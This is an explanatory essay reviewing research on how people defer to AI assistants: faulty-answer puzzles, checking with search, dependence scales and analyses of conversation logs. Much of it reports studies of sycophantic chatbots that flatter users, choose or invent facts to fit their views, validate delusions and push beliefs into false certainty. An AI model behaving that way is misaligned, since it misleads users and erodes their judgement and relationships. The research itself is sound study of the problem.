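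People also have little reason to check an answer they feel sure of. Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

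### Pay, feedback and time pressure

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's faulty answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback together reduce unchecked acceptance of AI answers but don't eliminate it.

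There is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm a faulty assistant did to accuracy. The ordinary group scored about 12 points lower with the faulty assistant than alone, and the motivated group scored about 19 points lower. Each person did only one puzzle without the assistant, so the difference between 12 and 19 may be chance. Pay and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without help, so the motivated group may have rejected more bad answers simply because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, since the same people got both.

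The second experiment tested time pressure by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chat slightly less often than people with no limit (49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9%) and followed faulty answers at about the same rate (72.3%, against 74.6%). Time pressure mostly hurt their own reasoning, as their accuracy without the assistant was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no limit. In the pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a faulty answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without it. Those who rejected a faulty answer more often gave another wrong answer or ran out of time.

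The pressure on a nurse during a busy shift differs from the pressure in Shaw and Nave's study, where participants had no second source to check. On a shift, pressure may determine whether she checks one at all.

### Do puzzles resemble everyday questions?

Most questions that people ask an assistant contain no deliberate trap, and most assistants are wrong less than half the time. Shaw and Nave also told online participants not to use outside aids, so the experiments tested only one form of checking, which was working the puzzle out again. Participants may also have been following a sensible habit. If someone's own assistant is nearly always right about such things, following it without much thought is a good policy, even though it fails when an assistant is rigged to give wrong answers.

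Shaw and Nave accept that their laboratory setting and choice of puzzles limit how far their results apply to ordinary life, and they call for field studies. Their results do partly answer the point about habit. If people deferred only because they thought the assistant was accurate, evidence of its mistakes should have weakened their deference. With feedback and pay, participants still followed more than half of the faulty answers. But each participant saw only about three faulty answers, which is little evidence against months of good experience elsewhere.

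The researchers also don't claim that deferring to AI is always a mistake. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article on their work, says deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw points out that using the assistant in the experiment was optional and says the researchers were struck by how often people used it.

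Some thin evidence also comes from ordinary work. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on software engineering students who stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. It bases its claim that reliance reinforces itself on two students who turned to AI even more when they got stuck. One got a clear explanation of the mistake from a different model, but admitted to having been unable to work out the problem alone. The other had used AI for unfamiliar parts of a project and found it hard to tell whether the AI's many changes were on the right track.

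### When a search engine is one click away

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions each, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with links to its sources, and the answer was wrong about half the time. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

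Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Which question they were answering made almost no difference to whether they checked, and they were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were somewhat more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject correct ones.

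Checking didn't reliably help either, as people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think the chatbot's answer anchored participants, who then looked for a page that agreed with it and stopped at the first one they found. That is plausible, but every participant saw the chatbot's answer first, so the study has no comparison group to test it.

The choice of questions offers another explanation. For each one, the researchers picked the most common misleading answer in the search results and had the chatbot give it, so anyone who searched was quite likely to find the same error. For example, the chatbot's wrong answer to the biodiversity question was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, the correct answer. Participants who searched did check, but their sources weren't independent of the chatbot's answer.

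People who opened more AI pages, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, tended to be more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting these pages as a strategy. But individuals did no better on questions where they opened more of these pages than they usually did. People who consult several AI systems may just differ in some other way that makes them more accurate.

The sample probably understates how many people never check. Participants had to install the tracking extension, and most of those who started the survey gave up at that stage. Those who stayed may also have checked more because they knew their browsing was being recorded. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This removes people who weren't trying, but it could also remove people who simply accept what a chatbot tells them.

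### When the alternatives are out of sight

Google now puts an AI-generated summary at the top of many search pages, so readers can get an answer without choosing a source to open. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. In March 2025, 58% of these adults made at least one search that produced such a summary.

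The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports data from nearly 69,000 searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without.

The fall from 15% to 8% doesn't directly measure how much less people check. Pew didn't assign the summaries at random, and Google may show them more often for questions that a sentence or two can settle. Clicking may also be the only way to get an answer when there is no summary, whereas people who have read a summary may click to check it. The 1% figure is more informative, since following the links in the summary is the simplest way to check it against its sources. Similarly, the chatbot that Yazan and colleagues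 studied gave working links with its answers, but those links made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened.

The Pew data are also more than a year old, and Yazan and colleagues noticed that Google often changes how it presents its AI answers, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

### Trust and tone

People who trust AI more tend to check it less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. In the study with web search, trust best predicted who wouldn't open other websites. High-trust participants were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to catch its errors. One participant said, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

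However, both studies measured trust after the task. Someone who has just accepted six answers from a chatbot may report trusting chatbots partly for that reason, so the correlation doesn't prove that trust came first.

Feeling familiar with a subject may do little to help people catch wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

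Fluent, confident wording is another likely cause. Shaw says in the Wharton article that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", while a human expert hesitates and sometimes admits to not knowing. This explanation fits the research on fluency and truth, but his experiments can't confirm it because the assistant's faulty answers were all confident, with no hesitant ones for comparison.

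Yazan and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone. Half of their participants got a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong, which the researchers describe as a subconscious influence on overreliance. But warmth raised agreement with correct answers by nearly as much. The effect on wrong answers was just statistically significant, the effect on correct answers just missed significance, and the effect on all answers combined wasn't significant. Warmth may make people more likely to agree in general, if it has any effect, but there is no good evidence that it works specifically on wrong answers.

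### Questions with nothing to check against

The nurse could have looked Kant up, but someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a relationship has no reference work to consult. She can ask a friend, but if the friend disagrees with the assistant, she can't tell from that which of them is wrong.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people phrase such questions. They call it oracle use when a person asks the model to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or wording. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is oracle use, but asking what factors might make the criticism fair is not. They had a language model sort prompts this way, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human annotators.

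In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of the personal questions about how to understand people or what to think of their conduct asked for a verdict, compared with about half of the questions about what to do or write. Oracle use also rose steadily in 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their own accounts, covering December 2022 to August 2026. These were committed users, though, because participants needed more than 50 past conversations and a habit of asking AI about personal matters. Most of the people who qualified didn't complete the study.

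People who ask an AI system for a verdict don't necessarily accept it. They may type "Am I being unreasonable?" because it is shorter than asking for a range of perspectives, then ignore the reply or ask a friend too. The logs record how people ask, which is only indirect evidence of how far they defer to the answers.

People may also accept answers without checking because they don't notice how often they hand over a judgement. Before seeing their data, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, when it was first. About two thirds expressed surprise at the results. Even so, 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted to, while 23 said they used it too much.

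To find out whether people treat AI differently from other advisers, Cheng and colleagues had 520 participants discuss a personal decision with a language model. Some knew it was an AI, and others believed it was another participant. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. People may expect more definite answers from a machine, but the replies also differed in style between the two groups, which could explain some of the gap.

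The chatbot's behaviour matters too. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to one of three chatbots. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with and affirmed its users, 5.5% to one that contradicted them, and 4.4% to a balanced one that did neither. The gap between the balanced chatbot and the others was small, about one message in a hundred, but the share rose over the three weeks in the sycophantic group, mainly because people increasingly asked the chatbot to interpret their own feelings and other people's behaviour.

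## What changes when the assistant adapts to its user?

An assistant that agrees with its users is a poor check on their views. Suppose the nurse goes back to her assistant before the committee meets and types, "I'm going to argue that Kant ruled out every lie. Is that right?" The assistant could say yes because of what Kant scholars have written or only because of what she typed, and she couldn't tell which from the answer.

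Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, because companies adjust their models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to answers they agree with. But a model can also have good reason to change its answer after hearing from the user, and *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to measure these justified changes separately from sycophantic ones. For example, if a nurse asks whether she should lie to a dying man, the fact that he has asked not to hear bad news is relevant information, but the strength of her feelings about lying is not.

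By Goldman's test, an assistant that would agree with the nurse whether she was right or wrong gives her no evidence for her view, so its agreement should not change her confidence. She will probably feel surer anyway, because she thinks she has asked for a second opinion.

Stored information about a user could have a similar effect even when she doesn't state her view. Personalisation means adapting answers to information about an individual, such as a profile or summaries of past conversations. This is often useful, since a pharmacist and a schoolchild need different explanations of the same drug. But if the assistant has a record of the nurse's earlier arguments about lying, it might answer even a neutrally worded question in a way that fits her views.

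### A model of a belief spiral

Press reports described people who became certain of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) then asked, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, whether this could happen to someone who reasons well. They simulated a Bayesian user, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

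In their example, the user doesn't know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that worry 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines.
3. It reports one fact to her. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
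4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

In the simulations vaccines are in fact safe. Any given fact has a 2/5 chance of being worrying if vaccines are safe and a 3/5 chance if they are dangerous. A worrying reply therefore multiplies the user's odds of danger by

$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

and a reassuring reply divides them by 1.5. She starts at even odds. Suppose she mentions a doubt about the flu shot and the chatbot replies with something worrying. She is now 60% sure of danger, which makes her more likely to voice the doubt again and get another worrying reply.

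| Worrying replies minus reassuring replies | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% |
| 5 | 88.4% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

If the chatbot made up all twelve replies to match her doubts, the correct multiplier was 1 every time, and she should still be at 50%. She did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about how the chatbot chose its replies.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user said, also misled users, but less often, so falsehood alone doesn't account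 for the spirals into false belief.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the model, when vaccines are safe, each fact has a 40% chance of being worrying, so the chance that at least one of two facts is worrying is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can therefore give a worried user a worrying fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she can expect more worrying replies than reassuring ones, even though most facts are reassuring.

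### Does it help to know about sycophancy?

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and updates her estimate of how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she noticed the pattern and gave the replies little weight. A truthful sycophant misled this user more than one that invented things, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

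However, probability theory limits how often an informed user can be misled. If she starts at even odds and her model of the chatbot is accurate, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. A higher rate would mean that her 99% confidence overstated her accuracy. In the simulations, the high rates occur only among users who wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. Real people may not use a warning as well as the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues mention two men in press reports who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling.

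The model leaves out much of ordinary life. It allows only two possible answers, treats every reply as independent evidence, and assumes the user never forgets anything, gets bored or asks anyone else. The level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on an earlier test of how models respond to users who disagree with them. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in that test switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

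Some people can probably resist a spiral better than the ideal reasoners that Chandra and colleagues describe as an upper bound. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot can't spiral, and in the experiment on pseudoscientific beliefs, people largely held to their initial convictions. The simulations show that a spiral can happen without stupidity or wishful thinking, but they don't measure how often real users have one.

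### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths use a slightly different model of sycophancy, in which the chatbot draws examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true. They prove that the conversation doesn't change the average probability that many users assign to each hypothesis. But an individual user can become steadily more certain of the hypothesis she started with, so users as a group can gain confidence without getting any closer to the truth.

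To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game based on a classic psychology task. Each player saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence, and players guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" will feel that she is right if she then sees 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would show her that she is wrong.

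| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Players given random sequences found the rule far more often, although about 70% of them still missed it. Their confidence fell sharply, mostly as a sensible response to seeing their guesses fail. The average change in their confidence is also less certain than the other groups' averages, because 16.1% of them gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses.

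A fifth chatbot was told to praise players and make them feel clever, but not which numbers to show, and 11.8% of its players found the rule. Flattery was therefore no worse than the default, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more. GPT-5.1 may not have chosen its examples to please players, since a model can treat a guess as a request for examples that illustrate it, but such examples would mislead the player in either case.

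Number puzzles are abstract, and people have little at stake in them. The effect could be weaker for political beliefs, which people hold more firmly to begin with, or stronger if models are more cautious about giving offence on political topics. Batista and Griffiths raise both possibilities but did not test them.

### Who was in the right?

People also ask chatbots about quarrels, where the user supplies nearly all the evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The team ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

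They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences in the imagined disputes were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 for repair.

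These figures compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, and there was no neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that the live experiment's disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from people who lost confidence after criticism. The team had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The imagined disputes had a consensus to compare with, but nobody knows who was at fault in the live conflicts, so participants who felt more in the right weren't necessarily mistaken.

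Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chat, people trusted the approving chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They often called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and did so about as often when it approved as when it disapproved. People evidently couldn't tell agreement from impartiality. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI thought less of it than those told it came from a person, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

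Since people who trust a chatbot more tend to check it less, sycophancy could also discourage checking. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure this.

Sycophancy has similar effects on political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. People preferred it and thought it was unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased.

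Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to one-sided facts and the enjoyment of the conversation to validation. This agrees with the results from the simulated truthful sycophant and the number game. So if a company removed the compliments from its assistant, users would notice, but the selection of facts would still shift their opinions.

### Five days with a personalised assistant

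Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation without deliberately adding sycophancy. The team works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a language model about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions. Another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. The control group's chatbot received no information about them.

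At the end of the study, the researchers tested overreliance by asking participants to come up with unusual uses for a household item, with suggestions from an AI. Participants believed that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers, but some of the suggestions were impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The average differences were 0.12 suggestions for the memory group and 0.17 for the profile group, though the margins of error allow for an increase of about half a suggestion in either. Personalisation also made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how much they regretted what they had shared.

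These null results are evidence against the idea that a few days of personalisation makes people generally gullible. They are weaker evidence about the effect of personalised advice, because knowing someone's life history doesn't help an assistant make a bad suggestion for using a household item more convincing. A more direct test would give people faulty advice about their own relationships, based on their profiles.

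The memory group did accept more of the *plausible* suggestions than the control group, by about half a suggestion on average (*p* = 0.027). This result was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for their many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, accepting a plausible suggestion isn't overreliance. The memory group also revealed more about themselves as the days went on, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did.

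After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so its instructions on how to personalise are a more likely cause than information about the user.

In every group, people found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the week went on, and felt closer to it. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these trends to repeated exposure, but every participant used a chatbot and the topic changed daily, so the trial can't separate the effect of exposure from other effects of taking part.

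Participants in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but in the profile group, this decline did not occur for friends or experts. Friends are one of the few other sources people can use to check an assistant's advice on personal questions. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) also reports that sycophantic systems affect how people approach their closest relationships.

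Akbulut and colleagues note that a model could use what it knows about a person's outlook to tell her what she wants to hear, and that this might strengthen both effects. Their trial didn't examine this combination. They also instructed the chatbots to use only what people had told them and not to guess at more, and commercial assistants may not have these limits.

### Reports of delusions

Delusions are the most serious harms that people attribute to agreeable chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. In 95 reports, people described their own experience. The other 90 were about someone else, usually a relative or partner.

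Raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. Fifty of those 102 also described the chatbot validating the beliefs. The most common theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

These percentages don't measure the risk to chatbot users. The group's website invited people to report harm, so people who were helped or unaffected by chatbots had no reason to fill in the form, and many who were harmed will never have heard of it. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, but dividing 185 by that number would be meaningless because nobody knows what share of cases reached the group. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need a sample of users chosen without regard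 to whether they were harmed.

The reports can't establish the cause either. Someone who is becoming ill may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use may be partly a symptom. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness. The researchers had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use chatbots, and they couldn't confirm any diagnosis. They worked from brief recollections, and the raters' agreement on whether delusions were present was only moderate. The form for relatives and friends also included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, which may have made that theme more prominent.

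Most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT began to draw on memories from past conversations in April, the same month OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing fits the idea that sycophancy and memory contributed. But only 86 reports gave a date, and a form that opened in August 2025 would tend to attract recent cases whatever their cause.

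Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases as a reason for building their model. That count also comes from the Human Line Project, so it doesn't independently support the 185 reports.

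## How is dependence measured?

The reports to the Human Line Project came only from people who believed that a chatbot had done harm. Most people who depend on an assistant have no such harm to report, so researchers need other ways to find them. They can ask people about their habits, record how people respond to advice in experiments, search real conversations, or count the sources a person uses. The nurse would be hard to identify with any of these methods, because she doesn't know that she took a belief from an assistant.

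### Asking people about themselves

Several early questionnaires on AI dependence borrowed from addiction research and covered symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach may treat useful habits as an illness, since people also turn to language models to save time or get support. They wrote 26 statements, tested them on 526 people in the UK, and kept 12. Participants rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option.

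Six of the statements measure instrumental dependency, or relying on a model for thinking and decisions, such as "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" and "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy". The other six measure relationship dependency, or treating the model as a companion, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". The two scores are related, but using both fitted the British answers much better than using a single score. A manager who runs every decision past an assistant would therefore get different results from a lonely person who chats to one every evening.

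Researchers have since translated the scale into several languages. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, gave it to 386 people in Spain, with an average age of 28. They accepted only people who used a language model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so the results don't measure how common dependence is among Spaniards. The two-part structure again fit the data, but less well. One index of misfit was 0.10, above the 0.08 that Yankouskaya and colleagues treat as the limit for an adequate fit. Tran and colleagues argue that this index often overstates misfit in small statistical models, and they give more weight to other indices that were acceptable.

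The weakest item in the Spanish relationship scale was the reverse-scored statement "I use it solely as a tool". Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, dropped it after testing the scale on 387 people. They gave the questionnaire to 55 of the participants again a week later and found the scores satisfactorily stable, although a week is a short interval for measuring a habit that may take months to form.

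The average scores are hard to compare between countries. British participants rated the "go-to" statement 3.9 on average and Spanish participants 2.9, but the Spanish group agreed more with a statement about sharing private details (2.9, against 2.5). British users may depend more on AI for decisions, or the difference may come from the translation or from how the researchers chose participants.

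The scale is reliable in that people answer related statements consistently. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, normally runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.84 for the British instrumental scale and 0.86 for the Spanish one. But consistent answers don't prove that the statements measure dependence. Six statements about liking AI would also produce consistent answers, and in the British sample a favourable attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of a high instrumental score. The researchers compared the scale mainly with other questionnaires that the same people filled in, not with a record of whether they accepted wrong answers from AI.

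Yankouskaya and colleagues define instrumental dependency as a form of overreliance, but none of the 12 statements mentions wrong answers or checking. Someone who consults an assistant about everything and checks every answer could score high. The nurse, answering honestly, would probably score low because she asked about Kant once and feels no unease when she makes decisions alone.

Her case shows why a self-report can miss a dependence that the person is unaware of. To report it, she would have to remember that the claim about lying came from an assistant and know that she has no other grounds for it, but she has forgotten the source and never considered her grounds. Asking whether she feels uneasy without the assistant would not reveal the dependence either, because she keeps the belief when the assistant is switched off. The scale includes the statement "I use it sometimes without realizing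 how much time I spend immersed in it", which a person can agree with only if she has since realised how much time she spent.

People misjudge even habits that ought to be easier to notice. Most of those who donated their conversations to Cheng and colleagues couldn't name their most frequent use of AI. Self-reports can also overstate dependence, since someone who has read worrying articles about AI may describe an ordinary habit as dependence. Tran and colleagues recommend adding behavioural evidence such as usage logs. They also say it is too early to treat a high score as a problem in itself, because little evidence so far links it to harm.

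### Recording how people respond to advice

Experiments don't require people to know how much they rely on an assistant. In a common design, participants make an estimate, see some advice, and then give a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance towards the advice that they move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

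Suppose the nurse guesses that 60 out of 100 dying patients would want to know their prognosis. An assistant gives a figure of 90, and she changes her estimate to 84. She has moved 24 of the 30 points between her guess and the assistant's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.8. It would be 0 if she had ignored the assistant and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

A weight of 0.8 may be too high, too low or exactly right. If her errors and the assistant's are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest squared error on average is

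$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{user}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{user}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{assistant}}^2}$$

where σ is the typical size of each one's errors. If hers are twice as large as the assistant's, the best weight is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. If they are equally accurate, it is 0.5, and she has deferred too much. The weight of advice therefore measures influence, and a researcher needs separate information about accuracy to say whether the influence was justified.

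The formula also works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the nurse says 60, the assistant says 61 and she settles on 62, her weight of advice is 2, although she barely changed her mind. If the assistant also says 60, the formula divides by zero, and it can't capture any confidence she may have gained from the agreement.

For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers can use two proportions. One is the share of initial errors that people correct after getting right advice. The other is the share of right initial answers that they keep after getting wrong advice:

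$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to right after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{right answers kept} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose someone first answers 30 questions wrong, the assistant gets them all right, and she corrects 24 of her answers. Her first score is 24/30, or 0.8. On another 20 questions, she starts with the right answer and the assistant is wrong. She keeps her answer on 8, so her second score is 8/20, or 0.4. The table compares her with two people who don't try to tell good advice from bad.

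| Person | Errors corrected | Right answers kept | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24 − 12 = 12 |
| Always follows the advice | 1.0 | 0.0 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Never follows the advice | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

She got only two more right answers by using her judgement than she would have by always following the assistant. Her overall improvement doesn't show the 12 right answers she gave up. That improvement also depends on how good the assistant is. If she met 10 questions where it could correct her and 40 where it could mislead her, she would gain 8 right answers and lose 24, even though her two scores would be the same.

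These proportions improve on the simple rate at which people follow wrong advice, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because they exclude people who would have made the same mistake alone. But asking people for a first answer makes them think before they see the advice, which may make them more critical of it. It also rules out cases like the nurse's, since she started with no view on Kant and lying. Both proportions also leave out questions on which the user and the assistant start with the same wrong answer, so they don't capture cases where the assistant confirms a user's mistake.

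Experiments of this kind also need questions with known answers, and they usually end within an hour. They measure how much people rely on advice that they can recognize as advice. A different test is needed to find out whether people can still do a task without the assistant after using it for a long time.

### Classifying real conversations

Conversation logs show what people do when nobody has given them a task. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, on the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

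The study is about what the researchers call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers give the example of a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is scrubland, or pressure him into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't his own view. Or he might ask it to write his public comment and then submit a text that misstates his position.

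On this definition, deferring to an assistant counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these results. The nurse would be disempowered by a false belief about Kant, but not by an accurate one that she took on trust.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. Because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, there is a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses that power. The researchers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

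| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it for moral verdicts | The user systematically hands it moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user hands it some significant decisions | The user hands it many decisions across areas of life |

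To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and described what happened in them. The researchers then grouped and summarised these descriptions.

#### How accurate are the ratings?

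The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with a person's on a test set of English conversations, which gave 350 ratings. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

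A larger difficulty is that severe cases are rare. In the study, the model rated 0.076% of conversations, about 1,140 out of 1.5 million, as severe for reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to one conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a test with 350 ratings is far too small to rule this out. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise estimates.

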